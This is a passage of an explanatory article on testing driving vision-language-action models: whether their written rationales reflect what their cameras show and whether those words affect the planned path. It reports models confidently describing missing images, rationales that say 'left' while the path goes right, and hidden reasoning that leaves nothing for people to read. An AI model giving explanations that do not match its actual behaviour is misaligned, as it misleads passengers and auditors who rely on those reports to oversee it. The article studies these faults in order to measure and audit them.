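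Nvidia planned for human-checked explanations to make up only about a tenth of its data. For large-scale labelling, it used models such as GPT-5. It gave them the video, the car's subsequent path and its manoeuvres, and instructed them to find the causes in the first two seconds. Fu and colleagues generated ORION's training answers automatically with another model, Qwen2-VL. Zhou and colleagues gave a large model from the same family the true manoeuvre as a hint, because this greatly reduced nonsensical explanations. The model was therefore explaining an outcome it had already been given.

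People checked 3,000 of Zhou and colleagues' explanations and found that 88.8% had no errors in the important objects, the causes or the action. However, the checkers could judge only whether a cause was plausible given the scene, because they had no record of the driver's own reasons.

All of these explanations describe someone else's driving, so a model trained on them learns what a well-informed observer would say about a manoeuvre. That commentary will often be correct, but the model hasn't necessarily learned to report what determined its own path. To learn that, it would need to train on explanations that depended on its own processing, and none of these sources provides them.

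Training data also affects what a model leaves out. Under Nvidia's labelling rules, a label may include only factors that bear on the decision, preferably the most immediate one. If a car is waiting behind another at a red light, the label should give the car in front as the reason, not the light. Alpamayo may have learned from such labels to leave out the light, or a cyclist who doesn't affect its path, so the omission is weak evidence that it missed either of them.

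Asking a model direct questions can fill some of these gaps, as it does with human drivers. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset for this purpose, produced at Wayve, with 28,000 short videos and 419,000 annotations. A model that can answer questions can be asked whether there is a cyclist, even if its commentary would never have mentioned one, but its answer may be false.

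### What writing costs

Talking can make it harder for a human driver to spot hazards. The nearest equivalent for a driving model is delay, because generating text takes time and computation, and a words-first model can't produce its path until it has finished writing.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports timings on one of Nvidia's workstation graphics cards. The model takes about 20 milliseconds to encode and process the images, 70 to write a 40-token rationale and 9 to generate the path. The total is 99 milliseconds, compared with 29 for a version that produces only a path.

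Suppose the car is travelling at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, when a pedestrian's legs become visible under the lorry. The distance it covers while the model writes is

13.4 m/s × 0.070 s = 0.94 m

So the commentary makes the car travel a little under a metre further before it can begin to respond, a much shorter delay than speaking caused the coached drivers in Young and colleagues' experiment.

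The rationale takes so little time only because it is short, at 40 tokens or about thirty English words. At the same rate, an 80-token rationale would take 140 milliseconds, during which the car would travel 1.9 metres, and would bring the total to about 169 milliseconds. *Alpamayo-R1* gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, which the model would exceed with a 41-token rationale.

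Other models are much slower. The table shows how far a car would travel at 13.4 metres per second before a new path was ready. The OneVL figures come from Tang and colleagues' survey. The hardware and tasks differ between models, so only the two rows for the same model can be compared.

| Model | Form of reasoning | Time to a path | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | None (path-only version) | 0.029 s | 0.4 m |
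| Alpamayo-R1 | Written, 40 tokens | 0.099 s | 1.3 m |
| AutoVLA | None (fast mode) | 1.07 s | 14 m |
| AutoVLA | Written (slow mode) | 10.5 s | 141 m |
| OneVL | Hidden | 4.46 s | 60 m |
| OneVL's comparison model | Written | 6.58 s | 88 m |

AutoVLA's slow mode took at least 7.6 seconds to produce a path that covers only five seconds of driving. On a real road, the whole plan would be out of date before the model had finished it. This matters less in a simulator, which can pause while the model computes.

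A driving model can take longer to generate its path than its rationale. In a version of Alpamayo-R1 that generated its path token by token, the path took 222 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the rationale. Nvidia cut the total to 99 milliseconds by changing the path decoder, without shortening the rationale.

### Shorter, rarer and hidden reasoning

The simplest way for developers to reduce the commentary is to shorten it. The Alpamayo models use a single sentence, and Zhou and colleagues penalised long reasoning in AutoVLA's final stage of training. That stage, which also rewarded good driving, cut the average running time by 66.8% and raised the driving score by 10.6%. A short rationale can still be good evidence for whatever it mentions. But a sentence about the lorry and the crossing has little room to mention a cyclist on the other side of the road, so the shorter the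 rationale, the less an observer can conclude from an omission.

AutoVLA saved some computation by learning to use its fast mode, which skips reasoning, in straightforward scenes. This is sensible as long as it identifies those scenes correctly. If it fails to detect the pedestrian behind the lorry, it may treat the road as clear and skip the reasoning that could have revealed the mistake. A model like this produces no commentary when it classifies a scene as easy, whereas human drivers tend to go quiet when the driving is difficult.

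The model in *AutoMoT* (2026) runs its reasoning and its path generation at different frequencies so that generating text doesn't delay the path. The text can therefore lag behind the car's actions. Suppose such a model wrote one rationale and planned ten paths per second. At 13.4 metres per second, the car would travel about 12 metres between the first path and the last, while the rationale stayed the same. A display could still show "road clear" after the car had begun to brake for a pedestrian. Police trainees who "talk historically" have the same problem, but with a model, a developer can at least record when it wrote each sentence and which images it had received by then.

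Hidden reasoning goes further, replacing the written steps with internal numbers that nobody can read directly, so the commentary disappears. OneVL uses six sets of these numbers, four for visual information and two for language. Tang and colleagues report that it scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark, compared with 88.29 for the model with written reasoning, so hiding the reasoning saved about two seconds without lowering the score. A developer could train another component to translate the hidden reasoning into words, but the commentary would then come from that separate component, and somebody would have to check its translations.

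### What has run on real roads

Computing demands also limit which of these models can drive a real car. Fu and colleagues tested ORION in a simulator and acknowledge that it needs too much computation for real-time driving. Zhou and colleagues describe AutoVLA as nearly real-time, producing about one path per second, but heavily dependent on powerful graphics processors.

Two of the models have driven on real roads. Wayve tested LINGO-2 on public roads, and Nvidia reports that a test vehicle running Alpamayo-R1 handled complex urban situations without human intervention, though it gives no mileage. Neither company's account describes a car on sale that shows its commentary to the people inside. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* says that LINGO can narrate its driving and answer questions as it drives, but customers may not get this feature.

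How soon the commentary is needed depends on who uses it. Engineers who study a drive afterwards can wait ten seconds for a detailed explanation, as long as they remember that the car may have driven without one. A passenger who is supposed to step in when the commentary leaves out a pedestrian must hear it in time to brake.

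## Whether a model's words match what its cameras show

A passenger who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" needs the model to have written it because its cameras showed a pedestrian. To check this with a grounding test, the tester runs the model on a clip, runs it again with the visual evidence changed or removed, and compares the words. In the clip of the lorry beside the crossing, the tester could erase the pedestrian's legs and leave everything else alone. If the model still writes "slowing for the pedestrian", something other than the legs produced the sentence, perhaps the crossing or the lorry.

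Over many clips, this gives two rates: how often the model mentions a pedestrian who is there, and how often it mentions one whom the tester has removed. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(mention | pedestrian present) / P(mention | pedestrian removed)

By Bayes' theorem, the sentence multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is there by this ratio. Suppose the chance beforehand is 50%. If a model mentions pedestrians in 90% of the original clips and 60% of the edited ones, the ratio is 1.5, and the sentence raises the chance only to 60%. For a model with rates of 90% and 3%, the ratio is 30 and the chance rises to 97%. A tester who used only the original clips would score both models at 90%.

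### Why matching a reference description proves less

Developers more often compare a model's text with a reference answer. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which also tests models by removing objects from their camera images, points out that a high score on this comparison doesn't show that the text is based on the scene.

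Traffic is repetitive, so a model can often guess the reference answer. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) examined DriveLM, a widely used set of driving questions, in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (VLMs are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.) For questions about what the car would do next, the reference answer was "going straight" about 78.6% of the time. A model that always gave this answer would score well on those questions without using a camera.

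Some scoring methods make this worse by counting the words that two texts share. "Slowing for the pedestrian on the left" and "slowing for the vehicle on the left" share six of their seven words but name different road users. Xie and colleagues found that such scores were too high for a model trained on DriveLM, because the model had learned the format of the answers.

### Black and damaged images

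Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions and put them to 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two models adapted for driving. The models answered questions about still images from recorded drives and were not driving themselves. The researchers damaged the images in 15 ways, including fog, darkness, motion blur and a blocked lens, and in a final condition replaced them with black images.

Some questions asked how a particular road user was moving and offered three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the seven models that Xie and colleagues compared in detail. People scored 93.3% with clear images.

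| Model | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the models did about as well without images as with them. The other three dropped to guessing level or below, so their original scores depended on the images. Scores on clear images don't distinguish the two groups.

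The result partly reflects the questions, which named the camera and gave the road user's position in the image. A model could use these clues to guess how a car was likely to be moving, and the equal totals show that a model could score 59% on this test without seeing anything. GPT-4o may still have used the clear images, since it could have got different questions right each time.

Open-ended answers also scored almost as high without usable images. An automatic grader gave GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do 75.8 out of 100 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. Advice such as "maintain a safe distance" suits almost any road, so a model can give it without seeing the road.

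Damaged images affected people much more than they did most of the models. When the task was to predict the behaviour of the car carrying the camera, people's average score fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell from 45.4 to 44.3. The models also rarely mentioned the damage unless the question did. When asked, two versions of LLaVA-1.5 could identify the type of weather damage in 62% and 70% of cases, yet LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" whatever the picture showed. So an engineer can't rely on a commentary to reveal that a camera has failed, even if the model can detect the failure.

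### What newer models do without a picture

GPT-4o and the other models in that test are now old, but newer models still describe things they have not been shown. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models readily produced detailed descriptions of images they had not been given. They also scored highly on general and medical image tests without the images. Their scores fell markedly when they were told that they had no image and should guess.

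The wording of the instructions therefore affects the result of a missing-image test. Removing the image without telling the model is more realistic for driving, because a model isn't told to guess when a camera is blocked.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six small open models on yes-or-no questions from the driver's point of view, such as whether to turn on the headlights. They made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear-weather photographs. The models' answers differed between the clear and altered versions in 13% to 39% of pairs. When the researchers asked some of the models for explanations without giving them an image, the models often gave confident driving advice and didn't mention that the image was missing.

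The low rates of change are hard to interpret on their own. Many answers should stay the same, since fog doesn't alter whether there is a junction ahead, and a model could also change an answer that had been right. A bias towards one answer is a clearer sign of poor grounding. Moondream, the model least sensitive to weather, was right on 76.0% of the questions whose answer was yes and 46.5% of those whose answer was no. On clear daytime scenes, where many precautions are unnecessary, it was right only 36.6% of the time, which suggests that it often endorses precautions the scene doesn't call for.

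These six models have between two and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the leading models have. Small models matter for driving because a car has limited computing power, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can see.

### Giving models a hazard perception test

Vasileva (2026), in *Same Clip, Different Moment*, tested six much stronger models on 925 real clips of traffic and everyday accidents, some of which showed no hazard. For each judgement, the model saw five seconds of footage as 31 still frames. It had to decide whether to issue a warning now and rate the risk on a five-step scale from none to critical. Three people made the same judgements on 180 of the clips.

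The models did not drive, and they assessed each five-second window without using the previous one. The people could pause and replay the frames. Neither group was under the time pressure of a real drive.

In the clips with hazards, people warned 25% of the time one second before the annotated onset of the hazard, 56% half a second after it, and 84% half a second before the accident. Claude Opus 5.5 tended to warn earlier than people and had already warned in 57% of the clips one second before the onset. Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned much less often than people, in only 19% of the clips half a second before the accident.

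Whether a viewer gives a warning depends partly on the viewer's threshold, so Vasileva also compared each viewer's risk ratings just before and just after onset in the same clip. A viewer scored 1 if the rating rose, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it fell. An average of 0.5 means that the ratings didn't distinguish the two moments, and a viewer who rated everything as equally dangerous would get that score.

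The three people averaged 0.73. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon averaged about 0.67, close to the lowest person's score of 0.68. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged about 0.59, and the remaining two models about 0.55. Opus 5.5's ratings also separated the two moments less well than people's did, so a low threshold can't fully explain its early warnings.

Some early warnings may still have been good anticipation. In 29% of the dashcam clips from the larger of Vasileva's two sources, most of the human raters warned before the annotated onset. But people looking at the same frames warned less than half as often as Opus 5.5 did at that point.

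To find out what the models were responding to, Vasileva used video-editing software to erase the road user involved in the accident from 207 of the clips. As a control, the same software changed only that road user's colour, so both versions carried traces of editing. Half a second before impact, erasing the road user reduced the warning rate by between 16 and 62 percentage points, depending on the model. In clips where checkers confirmed the erasure, the reduction reached 77 points. Some of the models that warned too often still warned in cleanly edited scenes where a human observer saw no reason to.

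This is progress on the black-image results of 2025, although the tests are too different to compare directly. The best general models now react to a particular motorcyclist in a moving scene, though less selectively than people do. However, Vasileva asked for a warning and a risk rating, not a description. A model could warn because of the motorcyclist and still write "slowing for the car ahead" if asked for commentary.

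### Models that drive

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse test on models that both plan a path and write a rationale, adding hazards to real recorded scenes. They placed a computer-generated pedestrian or stationary car in the vehicle's path, in every camera view and earlier frame that should have shown it. An ordinary object detector found the additions in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

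Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, recognised the inserted pedestrians in their rationales. This is good evidence of grounding, because the pedestrians were not in the original recordings. (What the planned paths did about them is another matter.)

The results were different for stationary cars. In the scenes from Nvidia's own dataset, Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to expect the vehicle in front to be moving. In Endsley's terms, a model might perceive the car but fail to understand that it is stationary. Not mentioning that the car is stationary is weaker evidence of a mistake than saying it is moving, but the omission matters because the car is blocking the road.

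None of these tests gives much credit for anticipating a hazard that is still out of sight. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) could provide material for a test that does. It contains 523 driving scenarios. In the largest group, which has 153, a road user is hidden from view, but the road layout or someone else's reaction suggests they are there. Across all the scenarios, the median time between the first clue and the visible danger is 1.63 seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 22 metres in that time, so a model that mentioned the danger at the first clue would give a passenger or a planner useful extra time.

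### Looking for perception without words

A model's silence about a pedestrian is as ambiguous as a human driver's, but a developer can also look inside the network.

Some driving models make this comparison easy because they have separate outputs for detected objects. *Commit2Drive* compares what ORION's language model said when asked whether there was a hazard with what ORION's own detectors implied, as ORION drove in a simulator. The two disagreed in 12.9% of the frames that could be scored, and the language model was wrong in 84% of those disagreements. Overall, the detectors were right 95.5% of the time and the language model 87.0%.

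The words were wrong while the detectors were right in about 10.8% of frames (84% of 12.9%). The words were wrong in 13.0% of all frames, so roughly five out of six of these errors occurred when the information was available elsewhere in the network. The comparison somewhat favours the detectors, because a fixed rule worked out which detected road users were on course to hit the car, while the language model had to work this out itself. For red lights, where there was less to work out, the two were almost equally accurate.

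Other models have no separate detectors, so researchers train a small classifier, or probe, on the network's internal activity. The simplest kind multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds up the results:

P(pedestrian) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns the total into a probability. The researchers fit w and b to images whose contents they know, without changing the model. If the probe then works on new images, h must contain the information about the pedestrian.

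For *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues trained probes on simulated scenes that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They tested five small models, one of them in two versions, and compared the probes with the models' own answers. None of these models drove. In each row of the table, guessing would score 50%.

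| Model | Question | Model's answers correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Is there a pedestrian ahead? | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | Which of the truck's indicators is on? | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| DriveFusionQA | Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Ovis2.5 | Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0% | 64.9% |

InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing when asked which indicator was on, although a probe could read the answer almost perfectly from its final layer. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. They call it a perceptual failure when the probe also does badly, as it did for the direction the pedestrian was walking. That failure matters for anticipation because a driver needs to know whether somebody at the kerb is heading towards the road or away from it.

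Distance also made a large difference. Probes detected pedestrians almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres but less well at 30 to 50. At 30 metres, the pedestrian filled 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image. If that image were shrunk to the 448 by 280 pixels that Alpamayo-R1 uses, with the same field of view, the pedestrian would fill about 11 by 24 pixels, which is less than the area covered by one of the model's image tokens.

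### Telling an omission from a failure to see

Suppose a developer has a probe for pedestrians and two versions of the lorry clip, one with the pedestrian's legs visible and one with them erased. The table gives invented results for four models.

| Model | Words with legs visible | Words with legs erased | Probe, legs visible | Probe, legs erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Slowing for the pedestrian" | "Keeping speed" | 0.97 | 0.04 |
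| B | "Keeping speed" | "Keeping speed" | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| C | "Keeping speed" | "Keeping speed" | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| D | "Watching for pedestrians" | "Watching for pedestrians" | 0.97 | 0.04 |

B and C produce the same commentary, but B has registered the pedestrian and not mentioned them, while C has probably not seen them. The developer of B should work on the link between vision and language, and the developer of C on the cameras or the vision encoder. D has also registered the pedestrian, but its commentary is not evidence of that, because it writes the same words at the empty crossing. Those words may still be sensible beside a parked lorry.

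The edited version guards against a probe that detects crossings instead of pedestrians. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, takes a similar precaution. It keeps both images of a matched pair in the same set, either training or test, so its probes can't succeed by memorising the scene.

C's result is less certain than B's. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that such information can't be the basis for the model's words, because the last step from internal activity to words is a simple weighted sum. But a driving model's path decoder may process the activity in a more complicated way, so C could conceivably brake for a pedestrian whom neither the probe nor the commentary revealed.

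B's high probe score also doesn't mean that B uses the information about the pedestrian. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* notes that an accurate probe shows only that information is available. A network may encode the colour of every parked car without any of those colours affecting what it writes or does.

To test whether a model uses information in its descriptions, researchers have to change that information and watch the output. While a model described a scene, Theodoridis and colleagues pushed its internal activity in the opposite direction to the one their probes associated with a pedestrian. The pedestrian disappeared from the description in at least 94% of the usable cases for every model, and the rest of the description stayed accurate. The test was fairly generous, because they counted a success if any of several strengths of push worked. Even so, pushing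 DriveFusionQA's activity from one pedestrian towards two changed its description in only 3 of 38 cases, although a probe could read the number of pedestrians well.

These interventions changed what the models wrote. Researchers would need to run the same kind of experiment on the planned path to learn whether representing a pedestrian in the network's activity, or mentioning one in its commentary, also changes where the car goes.

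## Whether the car acts on what the model says

If a model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" because its cameras show a pedestrian, it passes a grounding test, but the sentence may play no part in slowing the car. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026) presents the written reasoning of the Alpamayo models as making driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". An auditor who reads that reasoning to find out why the car slowed needs coupling as well as grounding, because the words explain the car's path only if the path depends on what they mean.

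A coupling test measures how far the car's planned path moves when the model's rationale changes but the camera images don't. The tester lets the model write its rationale, then substitutes a different one before the model plans the path. Gabriel Manalu and colleagues did this with AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They left out OmniDrive because its planner doesn't take the rationale as an input, so changing the rationale couldn't move the path.

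### Editing a model's own words

Manalu and colleagues edited the rationale in five ways. Two kinds of edit removed its content, either by deleting it or by replacing it with filler text. The other three changed the decision text. "Mistake" edits rewrote it, for example to send the car the opposite way, and "negate" and "swap" edits altered it in other ways.

A path can also move because of the wording alone, since a sentence with the same meaning but different words gives the path planner different numbers to work with. The researchers therefore ran every scene with a paraphrase too, and subtracted its effect:

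meaning effect = D(original, edited) − D(original, paraphrased)

Here D is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points on two paths. Developers normally use ADE to compare a planned path with an expert's, but both paths here come from the same model, so a large value means that the path changed a lot, not that it got worse. Each comparison used the same scene and random seed, because Alpamayo's path decoder starts from random noise and a different seed could also change the path.

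For scale, the researchers measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked the cameras, then expressed the meaning effect as a percentage of that distance.

In an invented scene, a car travelling at 10 metres per second approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. The table gives the car's planned position along the road, in metres, after each second.

| Condition | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Mean distance from original path |
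|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Slow for the pedestrian at the crossing" | 10.0 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 | – |
| Paraphrase: "Reduce speed, someone is at the crossing" | 10.0 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 28.6 | 0.3 |
| Edit: "Keep speed, the crossing is clear" | 10.2 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 1.3 |
| Cameras blanked | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 5.0 |

The meaning effect is 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 metre, or 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras. With the false sentence, the car travels 2.6 metres further in four seconds, but it still slows for a pedestrian who, according to its rationale, is not there.

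The subtraction can understate small effects, because distances in different directions don't add up. Suppose rewording shifts a point on the path 0.3 metres sideways and the change of meaning shifts it 0.4 metres forwards. The point has moved 0.5 metres in total, so subtracting the 0.3 metres due to rewording leaves only 0.2 metres for the change of meaning.

### How far the paths moved

The researchers tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM. They tested both Alpamayo models, and AutoVLA again, on 349 real driving events from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table shows their average distances converted into percentages of the blanking effect.

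| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Negate | Mistake | Effect of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 3.28 m |

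AutoVLA and ORION responded mostly to whether a normal rationale was present. Deleting it or replacing it with filler moved their paths by about 16% of the blanking effect on average, compared with about 3% for edits that changed its content. Rewriting ORION's decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did (hence the slightly negative figure), but rewriting AutoVLA's had somewhat more effect, at 8% on one dataset and 10% on the other. Both models may plan differently without suitable text in the usual place because the input is unfamiliar.

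Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three changes of content. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three. Manalu and colleagues reported its response to a rewritten decision as 19.46%, the largest meaning effect in the study.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's rationale moved the planned path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did, so the model would have planned almost the same path if it had written nothing. In ordinary driving, then, the rationale seems to add little to what the path decoder already gets from the rest of the network, although a false rationale could still pull the path off course. An auditor who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" can't conclude that the car would have kept its speed without that sentence.

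### Is a blank camera a fair scale?

A model with blank cameras loses the lane markings, the bend ahead and all the other traffic, so its path can go wrong in ways that no sentence would describe. Manalu and colleagues use blanking as a reference point, not as a maximum. The 19% figure can't be read as the share of the driving that the words control, because a perfectly obedient model's score would depend on the instruction in the edit.

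A score of 19% on Alpamayo 1.5's scale could mean that the car followed one edit almost completely or that it barely followed another. Suppose an edit changes "nudge right" to "nudge left" in a rationale for passing a parked lorry. A car that moves half a metre left instead of half a metre right is a metre from its original path beside the lorry, and closer to that path before and after. If the distance averages half a metre, following the edit completely scores 0.5 / 3.28, or about 15%. If the edit instead changes "keep speed" to "stop", a car that brakes steadily from 30 miles per hour to a halt over 6.4 seconds is on average 14 metres behind where it would have been, which would score more than 400%.

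The raw distances are also hard to interpret. Beyond the effect of paraphrasing, rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. Average displacement error (ADE) doesn't distinguish a sideways shift from one along the road, though two metres sideways is more than half the width of many traffic lanes and two metres further along is about a sixth of a second's travel at 30 miles per hour.

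A more informative test would compare the path produced after the rationale is edited with the path the edited words describe. Another would erase the pedestrian named in the rationale from the scene, measure how much that changes the car's path, and use that change as the scale for judging the effect of the edit.

Some edits that change the meaning of the commentary should not change the car's path, even if the model relies heavily on its words. Tang and colleagues point out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car are far apart in language but equivalent for a driver who has to avoid them. Replacing one with the other should therefore have no effect. Edits that reverse the driving decision are a better test because they call for a different path.

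There is also a good reason for a model to ignore a false rationale. If a passenger says "all clear" while a pedestrian is stepping out, a sensible driver trusts what they see. Similarly, a model that keeps to its path when the camera images contradict its rationale may be safer than one that changes course. The rationale is still a poor explanation of the path, but developers shouldn't treat a low score as a driving fault.

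### A second study finds even less influence

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a more extreme version of the test, in which researchers inserted rationales calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had its camera images or the record of its recent movement. The researchers found that the rationale had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any condition. It had a small influence on a second model, OpenREAD, but only after they removed the images.

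Both studies found that removing Alpamayo 1.5's rationale hardly changes its path, but their results differ when the rationale is false. Different standards may partly explain this. A shift of 0.6 metres is easy to overlook when the inserted rationales call for paths tens of metres apart, and the matched seeds and paraphrases in the study by Manalu and colleagues make small shifts easier to detect. This would not fully explain the other study's finding of no measurable influence in any condition, so the size of the effect remains unsettled. Neither study suggests that the rationale is the main influence on the car's path.

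*CausalDriveBench* also concludes that current models produce their reasoning alongside the car's path instead of basing the path on it. Alpamayo 1.5's path decoder does receive the words, so for that model the conclusion can be true only of its behavior, not of its architecture.

### Erasing the object that the model named

Editing a model's rationale while keeping the scene the same tests whether the words affect the planned path. Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene, using realistic image editing to remove objects that AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models had named in their rationales. The models then wrote new rationales and planned new paths.

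The new rationales consistently left out the erased objects, which is good evidence of grounding. But the new paths did not always match the new rationales. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original rationale called for a nudge to the right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, the new rationale called for a nudge to the left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same.

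That example casts doubt on both rationales. If the car had been moving right because of the truck, its path should have changed when the truck disappeared, whatever the new sentence said. Apparently neither the truck nor the words about it had much effect on the path. Manalu and colleagues reached their conclusion by inspecting the outputs and don't give a rate of disagreement, so the test shows that such mismatches happen but not how often.

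### Saying left and going right

Manalu and colleagues did count mismatches in a simpler comparison that involved no editing. For every scene where the rationale specified that the car would go left or right, they checked which side the planned path ended on.

AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM (93%) and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV (89%). Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 cases (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), both close to the 50% expected by chance. ORION indicated a side too rarely to assess.

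These results and those of the editing test, where changing the content of the words affected AutoVLA's path less than Alpamayo 1.5's, can both be true because words can match a path without influencing it. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with its images, so if the instruction is to turn left, it can write "turning left" and plan a left turn without using what it wrote. AutoVLA's words may therefore give a passenger a good forecast of where the car will go but a poor explanation of why.

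The low rates for the Alpamayo models are harder to interpret, because a small nudge on a curved road can look like a contradiction. Nvidia's models give the path relative to the car's position and heading at the start. On a bend of radius R, a car that follows the road for a distance s ends up about this far to the side of its original heading:

sideways distance ≈ s² / 2R

Unless the analysis corrects for bends in the road, it can count a car that did exactly what it said as having gone the wrong way. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 86 metres in the path's 6.4 seconds. If it stays in its lane on a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, it ends up about 7.4 metres to the right of its original heading. If it also moves half a metre left to clear a parked lorry, it still ends up 6.9 metres to the right. Even on a bend with a radius of five kilometres, which most drivers would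 call straight, staying in lane takes the car 0.7 metres sideways, which is more than the half-metre move around the lorry.

The endpoint of the path also doesn't reliably show whether the car nudged in the stated direction. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset to leave more room around a hazard. By the end of the path, the car may have passed the hazard and returned to the middle of its lane. The side it finishes on would then depend on the road, and would match the stated direction about half the time.

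The distances fit this explanation. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended a median of 7.06 metres apart, as expected for turns at junctions, compared with 0.27 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.01 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. The commentary was probably mostly about turns for AutoVLA and often about nudges for the two Alpamayo models, so it would be a mistake to count all 84 of Alpamayo 1.5's mismatches as false statements. A fairer test would measure the car's position within its lane as it passes the obstacle, and count turns and lane changes separately.

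Some of the contradictions are probably real. In *Reasoning-Trajectory Misalignment*, dedarrow, a user of Alpamayo-R1, reports simulated drives in which the model wrote "nudge left to pass parked car", but the car then curved right and crashed. A bend in the road is less likely to explain a crash. This is one user's report, and it doesn't say how often this happens.

### Which Alpamayo-R1 they tested

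Manalu and colleagues treat Alpamayo-R1 as a model that learned only by imitating examples, without the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 received. This is correct for the public version, which has ten billion parameters. The version described in Nvidia's paper, *Alpamayo-R1*, had a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded, among other things, agreement between the words and the path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1*, the notes published with the model's code under its new name, confirms that the public version did not go through that stage. The coupling results therefore apply to the public version and not to the one in Nvidia's paper.

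Their comparison between the two Alpamayo models is less secure. They describe the versions they tested as differing only in the later stages of training, which would make reinforcement learning the obvious reason why Alpamayo 1.5 responds to more kinds of edit. But according to Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the newer model also has a different underlying language model, Cosmos-Reason2 in place of Cosmos-Reason. The same page lists three million training explanations, against 700,000 on the *Alpamayo 1* model card. (Nvidia is inconsistent about this, as its later *LLM Info* gives three million for both.)

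Another difference, which could matter more, is that users can steer Alpamayo 1.5 with written commands such as "turn left in 200m", according to Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). A model that has learned to change its path in response to written commands might also change it in response to a rewritten rationale. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after reinforcement learning to find out whether that stage made the difference.

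Manalu and colleagues did not test Alpamayo 2 Super, a much larger model that Nvidia released in August 2026. Nvidia says the Alpamayo models are meant to run in data centres as teachers for the smaller models that drive the cars. A smaller model could learn its teacher's paths and phrases without learning the same connection between them, so developers would need to repeat the coupling test on the model that goes into the car.

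### Training models without words or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model, each with some of the information missing, and compared how well they planned.

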